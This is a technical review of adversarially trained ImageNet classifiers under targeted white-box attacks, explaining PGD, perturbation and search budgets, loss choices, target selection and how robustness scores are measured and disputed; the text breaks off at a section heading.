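# Adversarially trained image classifiers under targeted white-box attacks with limited budgets

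## The attacker, the budget and the training objective

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The best classifiers of the past decade and more are neural networks, but a person can make them return a wrong label with high confidence by altering a picture very slightly in the right way. A picture altered for this purpose is called an *adversarial example*. *Adversarial training* counters this weakness by training the network on such pictures and generating new ones as the network's weights change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) tested 16 classifiers against 15 attacks and found that the adversarially trained networks were the most robust.

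Much of the early work used small images of digits, animals and vehicles. ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is a harder setting for the defender. Defense is harder still when the attacker has a full copy of the network, though causing one particular wrong label is more difficult for the attacker than causing any wrong label.

### Logits, loss and one altered photograph

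The last layer of a classifier gives every class a score, its *logit*. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for guacamole. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total, which here gives about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The *cross-entropy loss* for a label is the negative logarithm of that label's probability: 0.13 for cat, 5.13 for guacamole. Written in logits *z*, for label *y* and *C* classes, it is

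$$L(z,y) = -z_y + \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i}$$

Training lowers this loss for the correct labels. The training program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can run the same calculation but keep the weights fixed and change the pixels instead.

Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* demonstrates a targeted white-box attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet network with ordinary training. The network correctly labels the original photograph as a cat, and the attack's arbitrarily chosen target is "guacamole". The attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step to raise the probability of guacamole, then clips each pixel value to within 2 levels of the original on a scale of 0 to 255. The loss for guacamole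 is 4.19 after 10 steps, 0.58 after 20 and 0.0089 after 100, which correspond to probabilities of about 1.5%, 56% and 99%. The final image still looks like the same cat. An attack on an adversarially trained network works in the same way, but the ease of this one is weak evidence of how such a network would fare, since Inception v3 had no adversarial training.

### What the attacker knows and may change

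Security researchers call the assumptions about an attacker a *threat model*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one, a claim of robustness is impossible to refute or trivially false. The goal may be untargeted (any wrong label will do) or targeted (the attacker wants one chosen label, such as "guacamole").

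Researchers usually make the most generous assumption about what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the architecture and the weights, and can therefore compute gradients. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data. It concedes that this is a very strong assumption, made to test a system against the worst case. An older reason for the assumption is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A white-box attacker also knows which defence the network uses and can redesign the attack around it.

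The capability that matters most here is how far the attacker may alter the image. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that one level becomes 1/255. The *ℓ∞ limit* says that no single number may move by more than ε, the *perturbation budget*:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Take a red value of 120. With ε = 4/255 the attacker can set it anywhere from 116 to 124. With 8/255 the range is 112 to 128, and with 16/255 it is 104 to 136, about an eighth of the whole scale. Values near the ends have less room, because the result must still be a valid image: at 16/255, a value of 250 can fall to 234 but rise only to 255. The attacker may use the full allowance on every value in the picture at once. (Some papers write the same limits as decimals or in 256ths, so 0.031, 8/256 and 8/255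 all mean practically the same thing.)

This is a narrow picture of an attacker. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, chose it because it suits benchmarks, and expected real attackers to use methods that no such limit describes well. Carlini and his co-authors agree but still defend ℓ∞ testing. They argue that a network that fails under the ℓ∞ limit will almost certainly fail under looser ones, although surviving ℓ∞ attacks does not show that a network would survive realistic ones. That seems right, and it makes the ℓ∞ test more useful for ruling defences out than for approving them.

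Changing each value in an image by at most two levels out of 255 can be enough to make a classifier label a cat as guacamole. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this kind of sensitivity by starting with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. The same limit on each value therefore allows a larger shift when there are more inputs. With ε = 4/255 and an average weight of 0.001, the output shifts by about 0.01 for an image of 784 values and by about 4.2 for one of 268,203. The real gap is narrower because weights tend to be smaller where there are more inputs, and deep networks are not linear. The paper argues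 that they are close enough to linear for the effect to carry over, and shows that a one-step attack based on that assumption reliably fools them.

### Four datasets

The number of inputs is one of several ways in which the standard datasets differ.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
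| SVHN | House-number digits from street photographs, colour | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals, colour | Varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 or 299 × 299 | 150,528 or 268,203 | 1,000 | About 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation set) |

The effect of a given ε depends on the dataset. Tests on MNIST commonly allow 0.3, or 76.5 levels out of 255. A change that large would ruin a photograph, but people can still read an MNIST digit because nearly all of its pixels are either ink or blank paper. The usual figure on CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

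ImageNet tests also tend to use fewer images than the table suggests, because attacking a large network is slow. Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from the validation set. With that many images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so small differences between ImageNet defences may be due to chance.

### Two budgets

An attacker can be limited in how much they can change the image, measured by ε, or in how long they can search. The *search budget* sets the second limit through the number of steps the attack takes, the number of times it restarts from a new random point, and the number of target classes it tries. On ImageNet, every image has 999 wrong labels, and each requires a separate search.

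A robustness figure means little unless it states both the perturbation budget ε and the search budget. Every classifier looks safe when ε is tiny, and none should withstand an ε large enough to let the attacker replace the cat with a picture of guacamole. The search budget matters just as much. In Athalye's example, which used the same network and a fixed ε of 2/255 throughout, guacamole had a probability of only 1.5% after 10 steps, so an attacker who stopped there would almost certainly have recorded a failure. Ten steps later the attack had succeeded.

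The ranking of two defences can depend on the budget. Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε for two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with the standard method and the other with TRADES, a variant with a different loss. Under an untargeted iterative attack at 8/255, TRADES kept 56.8% accuracy and the standard method 48.3%. TRADES was still ahead at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) but had fallen behind at ε = 0.15 (about 38/255). They also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps, reasoning that a defence that takes 100 steps to break is more resistant than one that takes 10, even if both end at zero accuracy.

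The perturbation budget ε is part of a defence's robustness claim, while the search budget is usually part of the evidence for that claim. An attack that succeeds at 16/255 does not refute a claim of robustness at 4/255. The search budget is usually not part of the claim because few defenders would claim robustness only against attackers who stop at the tenth step. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes whatever time the best attack requires.

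A threat model can also limit the attacker's effort. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computational effort as part of an attacker's capability, along with knowledge and the perturbation limit, and cryptographers have long assumed an enemy with bounded computing time. But a cryptographic bound is meant to make an attack impractical, whereas going from 10 attack steps to 1,000 only multiplies a small amount of computation by a hundred.

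The number of steps varies widely in practice. Kannan and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks with perturbations of up to 16/255, made in at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each. A pixel that starts from its original value and moves steadily in one direction therefore needs at least eight of the ten steps to reach the limit. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran each attack until it stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

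### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_k\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_k+\delta_k),\, y_k\big)$$

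Here θ stands for the weights, *N* for the number of training images, *x*ₖ for one of those images, *y*ₖ for its correct label, δₖ for the change the attacker makes to it, and *f* for the network, which turns the altered image into logits. The condition under "max" is the ℓ∞ limit again, so no value may change by more than ε. Mądry and colleagues average over every image the data source might produce, but a training program can only average over the *N* images it has. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted change that increases the loss most for each image. The outer minimum is training, which chooses the weights that make the average of those worst-case losses as low as possible. In practice, a program alternates between the two, using the attack to alter a batch of images, adjusting the weights on the altered batch, and then running the next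 attack against the new weights.

*Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, still gives this as the common formulation. It is appealing because it sets a goal instead of listing attacks to resist. If the loss is small for every permitted change to an image, no attack within ε can succeed on that image, including attacks nobody has invented yet. As written, the inner part is untargeted, since it raises the loss on the correct label without favouring any particular wrong label. A network that fully met the goal would also withstand targeted attacks, because every successful targeted attack causes a misclassification.

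Nobody can compute the max in the training objective exactly for a network of useful size. Even if the attacker changes values only by whole levels, ε = 4/255 leaves nine choices for most values, and with 268,203 values the number of candidate images has about 256,000 digits. Training programs therefore use the best change that a short run of PGD finds instead. Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that this is good enough. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They added that PGD might miss isolated maxima with much higher loss, and the experiment did not include ImageNet.

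### Why an attack can only lower the figure

The gap between the best possible change and the best change found also affects testing. If an attack fools a network on 600 of 1,000 images, the network's robust accuracy is at most 40%, because a better attack or a larger search budget might also fool it on some of the other 400. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) states the general rule that a sub-optimal attack yields an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and so may give a false sense of security. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under their strongest attacks. Gowal and colleagues lowered that network's accuracy to 44.03% with a better search at 8/255. For a targeted attack, the measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve.

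Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Such proofs exist for some networks, but when Carlini and colleagues reviewed them in 2019, those for ImageNet covered only small perturbations, and each proof applied only to the particular images it was computed for. For most ImageNet defences, the published robust accuracy is an upper bound, and no useful lower bound is available.

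A drop of two points is harmless, but the bound becomes badly misleading under *gradient masking*, where unhelpful gradients make the attack fail and the network appears robust even though adversarial images exist within the budget. Picturing the loss as a landscape shows how this happens. Height is the loss on the correct label, the original photograph is the starting point, and the permitted changes form a fenced field around it. An untargeted attacker wants to reach high ground but can feel only the slope underfoot. In an ordinary network, following the slope leads fairly reliably uphill. A defence that masks gradients can put a small ridge beside the starting point, so the attacker climbs the ridge and stops there, although a mountain remains elsewhere in the field.

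*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) plotted the loss surface of an Inception v3 ImageNet classifier that had been adversarially trained with a one-step attack. Close to the original image, the surface bends sharply, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss further away. The gradient pointed in unhelpful directions even though it was larger on average than in the undefended network (0.17 against 0.10), so flatness was not the cause.

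Masking can arise as a by-product of training, as it does here, or from the design of the defence, such as a processing step that has no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven depended on masking by design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner cautioned that earlier work had found adversarial training difficult at ImageNet scale.

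## How a targeted attack works and what its score means

Most robustness figures for ImageNet classifiers come from PGD, but researchers run it with different losses, step counts and targets, and they count its successes in different ways. These choices greatly affect the score. One adversarially trained ImageNet network has scored 55.7% in one test and 7.5% in another, both at ε = 16/255.

### One run of the attack

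Suppose an attacker wants a network to label the cat photograph "guacamole" and may move each pixel value by up to 16 levels. The attack starts by adding a random number between −16 and 16 to every value, so a red value of 120 might begin at 111. It then repeats one update:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),\, t)\big)\Big)$$

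Here *x* is the original photograph, *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the altered version after *k* steps, *t* is the target label, *L* is the loss and α is the step size. The gradient has one entry for every pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss for guacamole would rise if that value rose. The attacker wants this loss to fall, which explains the minus sign. (An untargeted attack uses the correct label and a plus sign.)

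The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α. This suits the ℓ∞ limit, which applies to each value separately, so leaving less influential values alone would not let the attacker change the others more. The clipping step, or projection, then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. If α is 1.6 and each step lowers the red value, it goes from 111 to 109.4 after one step and 104.6 after four. A fifth step would take it to 103, which is below the permitted minimum of 104, so the projection sets it to 104.

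The attack checks the network's label as it runs. If the steps run out before the label is guacamole, the attacker can restart from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any run produces that label.

This procedure developed over several years. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step of size ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) split that step into many small ones and added a targeted version, always starting from the unaltered image. Mądry and colleagues started from random points, which makes the attack stronger, according to Kannan and colleagues.

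More restarts don't always widen the search. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) reviews earlier work suggesting that different random starts can give nearly identical logits, in which case the runs end in much the same place. Step size also matters. Gowal and colleagues found that a popular recipe, sign steps of about ε/10 with cross-entropy loss, was sub-optimal on every dataset and network they had tested over the previous year. They preferred to start with large steps and cut them tenfold halfway through and again three-quarters of the way through. They also replaced the plain sign with Adam, an optimizer that adapts each value's step to its recent gradients.

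### A linear example by hand

For a linear classifier, the best possible attack takes one line of algebra. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Let *g* be the cat logit minus the guacamole logit, and let *w* be the list of cat weights minus guacamole weights. As with the single linear unit described earlier, the attacker does best by moving every pixel value by the full ε according to the sign of its weight. To lower *g*, the change to value *i* is δᵢ = −ε sign(*w*ᵢ), and the gap becomes

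$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = g(x) - \varepsilon \,\|w\|_1$$

The sum of absolute values, written ‖*w*‖₁, is the ℓ1 norm. For this pair of classes, no attack within the limit can do better.

This example uses a toy image with four pixel values, all far enough from 0 and 255 to be raised or lowered freely. The logits are the same as in the earlier example, with 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for guacamole. The invented weights below give the change in the logit gap when a pixel value increases by one level.

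| Weight difference | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat minus guacamole | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Cat minus dog | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With ε = 16 levels, the attacker can reduce the gap between cat and guacamole by 16 × 0.40 = 6.4. The gap starts at 5, so it ends at −1.4 and guacamole overtakes cat. The perturbation is −16, +16, −16, +16. It also widens the gap between cat and dog from 2 to 2.64, so dog stays below cat and the network's label is guacamole.

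Dog starts much closer to cat, but the attacker can shift that gap by only 1.6, which leaves cat ahead by 0.4. The attacker needs an ε of at least 12.5 levels to reach guacamole and at least 20 to reach dog, so the class with the second-highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. The two targets also require different perturbations, which agree only on pixel 3. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once.

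### The reach of ten steps

A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker needs many steps, and a short attack may take too few steps to cross the permitted range. Xie, Wu and colleagues tested ImageNet networks at ε = 16 in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), using attacks of 10 to 2,000 steps from random starting points. The step size was 1 level, except in the ten-step attack, where they raised it to 1.6.

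Ten steps of 1.6 cover 16 levels, but the allowed range, from −16 to +16 around the original, is 32 levels wide. Suppose the best perturbation would raise a pixel value by the full 16. If the value starts at −16, ten steps only return it to its original level. It can reach +16 only if it starts at zero or above, which happens half the time. Averaged over all starting points, the value ends up 12 levels above the original, or three quarters of the allowance.

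In the linear example, 12 levels shift the gap between cat and guacamole by 4.8 on average, just short of the 5 that the attacker needs. With four pixels, a lucky starting point could still make the attack succeed. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of values, so the effect of the starting point largely averages out. Nearly every ten-step run on a comparable linear classifier would therefore fail to find an adversarial image, even though one exists well within the limit.

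Twenty steps of 1.6 levels would be enough for a linear classifier from any starting point. An attack that starts at the original image only has to travel half as far. Kurakin and colleagues used such an attack with 20 steps of 1 level at ε = 16, four more steps than it needs to reach the edge of the allowed range. On a deep network, some steps are wasted because the gradient for a pixel can change sign during the attack, which then has to undo earlier changes to that pixel.

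### Cross-entropy and the margin loss

The attacker also has to choose the loss. Cross-entropy for the target is the usual choice. The main alternative, the *margin loss*, works directly on the logits. For target *t* it is

$$M(z,t) = \max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t$$

which is the highest of the other logits minus the target's. The attack has succeeded once this number falls below zero.

With logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for guacamole, minimizing the cross-entropy loss and minimizing the margin loss change the logits in nearly the same direction. The cross-entropy loss for guacamole raises the guacamole logit with a weight of 0.99 and lowers the cat and dog logits with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The margin loss raises the guacamole logit and lowers the cat logit with equal weights of 1. The dog logit has a weight of 0 unless it becomes the highest logit other than guacamole.

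In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven losses for a targeted attack on small networks with ordinary training. The attack searches for the smallest successful change, measured by straight-line (ℓ2) distance. On MNIST, with random targets and one of their three methods for keeping pixel values valid, cross-entropy and a version of the margin loss both succeeded every time, but cross-entropy needed a change about 25% larger (4.35 against 3.47). When they computed the same margin from probabilities instead of logits, the attack succeeded only 44% of the time. Softmax pushes the probabilities of unlikely classes towards zero, so near the original image their gradient with respect to the pixels is tiny.

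Carlini and Wagner's explanation for the weakness of cross-entropy applies less to PGD. Their attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the loss, and no single constant suits cross-entropy throughout the search. PGD instead fixes a limit on the size of the change, so it has no constant to set. This may be why Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss perform equally well on most networks, though the margin loss does slightly better on some.

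Cross-entropy has a more serious failure in untargeted attacks. If a network gives the correct class a probability of essentially 100%, the gradient of the loss for that class is zero, so it gives no direction for changing the image. A targeted attack avoids this problem. If the correct class, cat, is at 100% and the target, guacamole, is at 0%, the targeted loss has a full-strength gradient on both logits. That gradient vanishes only when guacamole's probability is close to 100%.

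No loss is best on every network. Antoniou and colleagues tested 25 robust networks, including four ImageNet classifiers. Switching between losses partway through an untargeted PGD run gave a stronger attack on every network than using any single loss.

### Which wrong label to aim for

Most ImageNet tests draw one of the 999 wrong labels at random for each image, which measures the difficulty of a typical target. The *least-likely* target is the class with the lowest predicted probability for the unaltered image. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produced uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog, whereas the least-likely class for a dog might be an aeroplane. Kannan and colleagues used both kinds of target and reported the lowest accuracy across all their attacks.

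An attacker can also try every class. Carlini and Wagner did this on the small datasets and recorded the easiest and hardest targets for each image, along with a random one. On MNIST, their margin attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. On ImageNet, they tried only a sample of 100 targets per image. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) leaves an all-class ImageNet test out of its results because it could take several days even on 50 GPUs.

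The extra change needed to reach a chosen label, rather than any wrong label, seems to be smaller for larger images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size, including some built for robustness. Targeted attacks needed only modestly larger changes than untargeted ones, and the gap narrowed as the resolution rose. They measured changes by the ℓ2 norm, so the result may not hold exactly under the ℓ∞ limit. Their geometric argument for the effect assumes that each class is spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images, but their own measurements show real classes packed into small regions.

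### Many targets in the service of an untargeted attack

Targets are useful even to an attacker who would accept any mistake. In the linear example at ε = 16, an untargeted attack with the margin loss tries to raise the highest wrong logit above cat's. In the original image that logit is dog's, so the attack moves towards dog and gets stuck at a corner of the permitted range with cat still 0.4 ahead. Meanwhile, guacamole falls from 5 behind cat to 9.8 behind. The attack fails, although another corner of the same range gives guacamole. Cross-entropy starts in the same direction, because dog has about 20 times the probability of guacamole. Random starts help only a little, because the margin attack moves towards guacamole only if guacamole is already ahead of dog at the starting point, which happens about one time in ten.

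Gowal and colleagues designed the MultiTargeted attack to avoid this. At each restart, it picks a different wrong class and maximises that class's logit minus the correct one's, ignoring all the others. Any misclassification still counts as success, so a run that targets "guacamole" also succeeds if the model wrongly classifies the image as a dog. To save time, the attacker can limit the search to the *T* wrong classes with the highest logits.

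The toy case has three classes and an image consisting of a single number, which the attacker can raise or lower within a fixed range. Class 2 scores higher than the correct class near the left end of the range, while class 1's score rises towards the right end but stays below the correct class's. The margin loss uses whichever of the two incorrect classes scores higher, so its graph is a V with a peak at each end. Ordinary PGD climbs whichever side it starts on, and half of all random starts lead to the right-hand peak, where the attack fails. With two restarts, its chance of success is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted uses one restart for each incorrect class and always succeeds. In a more extreme version of the toy case, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time.

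Gowal and colleagues tested ordinary PGD with two restarts on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. It found a successful attack in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes were reachable and 92.39% when only one was. A good defence leaves few wrong classes reachable, so ordinary PGD is more likely to miss an adversarial image on the networks that look most robust.

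They also proved that MultiTargeted always finds an optimal attack on a linear classifier with *C* classes if it has at least *C* − 1 restarts and the permitted range is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the ℓ∞ range does. The difference between two logits of a linear classifier is itself linear, so it has no false peaks, and gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any starting point. The best attack overall is the best of these *C* − 1 maxima, one for each wrong class. The margin loss creates false peaks by taking the highest wrong logit first.

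The theorem extends to a deep network that is exactly linear throughout the permitted range around an image. Real networks are only roughly linear there at best, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better than MultiTargeted. PGD also did better on an adversarially trained MNIST network that they found to be far from linear, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted with the same number of gradient calculations. Adversarially trained networks for harder datasets tend to be closer to linear around each image, and MultiTargeted does better on them. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Qin and colleagues trained, accuracy at 8/255 was 55.26% under a strong untargeted attack and 49.79% under a multi-targeted one.

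For ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained networks at 16/255, using 200 steps and 20 restarts for each target. With equal computation, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD on all three, even when it targeted only the top two wrong classes. Targeting two classes takes 8,000 gradient steps per image, and targeting all 999 wrong classes would take about 4 million. Two of the networks, both from Xie and colleagues, were a plain ResNet-152 (a standard 152-layer design) and a network with added blocks meant to remove noise from its internal features. The denoising network was more accurate under ordinary PGD, but the two were on par under MultiTargeted.

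Fixing a target does not help every kind of search. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested black-box attacks, which see a network's outputs but not its gradients, on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Fixing a target made no statistically significant difference to the success rates. On the larger network, attacks either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed through the end of the search, and they failed on almost the same images with or without a target. The experiment used only 50 images, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

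### Three scores for one network

After a targeted attack, the classifier may give an image its correct label, the target label or some third label. Two scores are common. *Accuracy under a targeted attack* is the share of images that still get the correct label, and the *attack success rate* is the share that get the target label. Untargeted robust accuracy is a separate measurement, in which the attacker tries to cause any mistake.

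Qin and colleagues measured two of the three on the first 1,000 images of their ImageNet test set. They trained the 4/255 networks themselves and took the 16/255 networks from Xie and colleagues.

| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Untargeted robust accuracy | Success rate, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-152 | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Denoising ResNet-152 | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
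| Plain ResNet-152 | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Denoising ResNet-152 | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |

At a budget of 4/255, attacks that target a randomly chosen label almost never succeed, but untargeted attacks, which succeed if they cause any mistake, can reduce accuracy from about 69% to below 40%. At 16/255, most random-target attacks still fail, while untargeted attacks leave almost no images correctly classified.

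The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose that for every image, the attacker can make the network output exactly five wrong labels. A random target is one of those five about 0.5% of the time, so the targeted attack rarely succeeds and the network looks almost invulnerable. But its untargeted robust accuracy is zero, because the attacker can make it misclassify every image.

Accuracy under a targeted attack can look better still. Xie and colleagues counted an image as correct if it kept its true label, whatever the target was, and reported 55.7% for the denoising network at 16/255 after ten steps and 42.6% after 2,000. The table lists the same network at 7.5%. Longer attacks account for part of the gap between 55.7% and 7.5%, but the choice of target matters more. An attack aimed at a class very different from the true one may fail without ever testing a closely related class.

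Even when a targeted attack has a low success rate, the images that don't reach the target label may still be labeled incorrectly. If 42.6% of images stay correct and roughly 38% reach the target, nearly a fifth would have ended up with a third label, neither correct nor the target. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different attacks and different sets of images. The network got about a third of the images wrong before any attack, so some of the images with a third label may never have had the right one.

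In untargeted tests, *success rate* usually counts any misclassification. *RobustBlack* (2024) points out that it equals 100% minus robust accuracy only for a network with perfect clean accuracy. At 16/255, the plain network's accuracy falls from 64.1% to 6.3%. The attack succeeds on about 90% of the images that the network originally classified correctly, whereas subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives 93.7%.

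The choice of score matters for partially robust networks, but all the scores agree once a defence has collapsed completely. For example, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports a targeted attack on an ImageNet defence that succeeded 98.6% of the time at 16/255. The network's accuracy was 0.6% under that attack and 0.1% under an untargeted one.

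### The dispute over targeted evaluation

Athalye and colleagues made the best-known case for targeted scores on ImageNet. Many of its 1,000 classes are so similar that an error, such as labeling a German shepherd a Doberman, may mean little. They drew a random target for each of 1,000 ImageNet images and reported the attack's success rate alongside accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few, distinct classes, they used untargeted attacks. They reasoned that causing a chosen label is strictly harder than causing any error, so a targeted success is stronger evidence that an attack works. They also noted that defenders find it harder to show robustness to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones.

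Kannan and colleagues cited this recommendation when they measured every ImageNet accuracy in their paper under targeted attack. They also trained their networks only on targeted attacks. Xie and colleagues followed the same protocol.

Engstrom and colleagues, who included Athalye, replied that the recommendation was about judging attacks and does not extend to showing that a defence is secure. An attack that can force a chosen label is stronger than one that can only cause some error, but a network that resists only targeted attacks offers a weaker guarantee than one that also resists untargeted attacks. They also objected to the training method, because the min-max objective calls for the change that most increases the loss on the correct label, and lowering the loss for some other label is a different problem.

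Engstrom and colleagues are right about security, and the original recommendation doesn't contradict them. The worry about dog breeds is still reasonable, but a random target addresses it poorly. It tests one wrong label per image and gives little information about the other 998, many of which may be as absurd as guacamole and easier to reach. A better test would let the attacker aim for any label outside the true class's close relatives. Harmless confusions between breeds would then not count, and an attack could not fail merely because the randomly chosen target was hard to reach.

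Targeted scores can also be useful in practice at large ε, where untargeted scores may be too low to tell defences apart. In tests by Qin and colleagues, every network scored below 8% against untargeted attacks at 16/255. They suspected that this limit was too large, because some of the altered images appeared to contain visible parts of objects from other classes. Lowering ε to 4/255 deals with that problem while keeping the untargeted test. Switching to random targets at 16/255 also raises the scores, but it makes the test easier for the networks.

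When an attacker wants one particular label, the success rate is the natural measure. It should cover the labels an attacker might plausibly want, because an average over random targets can hide a few for which the attack succeeds nearly every time.

### What untargeted robustness implies for each target

A correctly classified image withstands every untargeted attack within ε exactly when no wrong logit can overtake the correct one:

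$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big( z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta) \big) < 0 \quad \text{for every } i \ne y$$

An image is robust to untargeted attacks if, for each wrong class, no perturbation within the budget makes the classifier predict that class. On ImageNet, that is 999 conditions. If all of them hold, no targeted attack can succeed on that image either. Passing a test with one random target does not establish even one of them, because the attacker might have succeeded with a longer search. Even a perfect search for a perturbation that makes the classifier predict guacamole would not show whether another could make it predict a dog. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate, way of running a targeted attack for every class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

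The same relation holds for a whole test set. If a network's true robust accuracy is 40%, a targeted attack can succeed on at most 60% of the images, whatever targets the attacker chooses. But a measured robust accuracy of 40% is only an upper bound on the true value, so targeted attacks could still succeed on more than 60%. If an attack makes the network give the wrong target label to 40% of the images, true robust accuracy is at most 60%, however well the network did in untargeted tests.

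A targeted attack can show that an untargeted attack is weak. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an Inception v3 network that they had trained on one-step adversarial examples. At ε = 16/255, their iterative untargeted attack left 23.2% accuracy, while an iterative attack aimed at the least-likely class left 1.5%, with the same step size and number of steps. The targeted attack had the harder goal but left lower accuracy, so the untargeted attack must have missed adversarial images on more than a fifth of the test set. One possible cause is that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes on images that the network classifies very confidently. Adversarial training is unlikely to be the main cause, since a network with ordinary training showed the same pattern (25.9% against 0.7%). AutoAttack, now the standard set of attacks for measuring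 robust accuracy, includes a targeted attack even though its score is untargeted.

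## The attack used during training: one step or many

Adversarial training can only use the image changes that its attack finds, and a better search takes longer. Each attack step runs the image forward through the network and carries the gradient back to the pixels, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that training with *K* attack steps per image takes roughly *K* + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. One step doubles the computation and 30 steps multiply it by 31, which helps explain why the first attempts on ImageNet used one step.

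### One-step training on ImageNet

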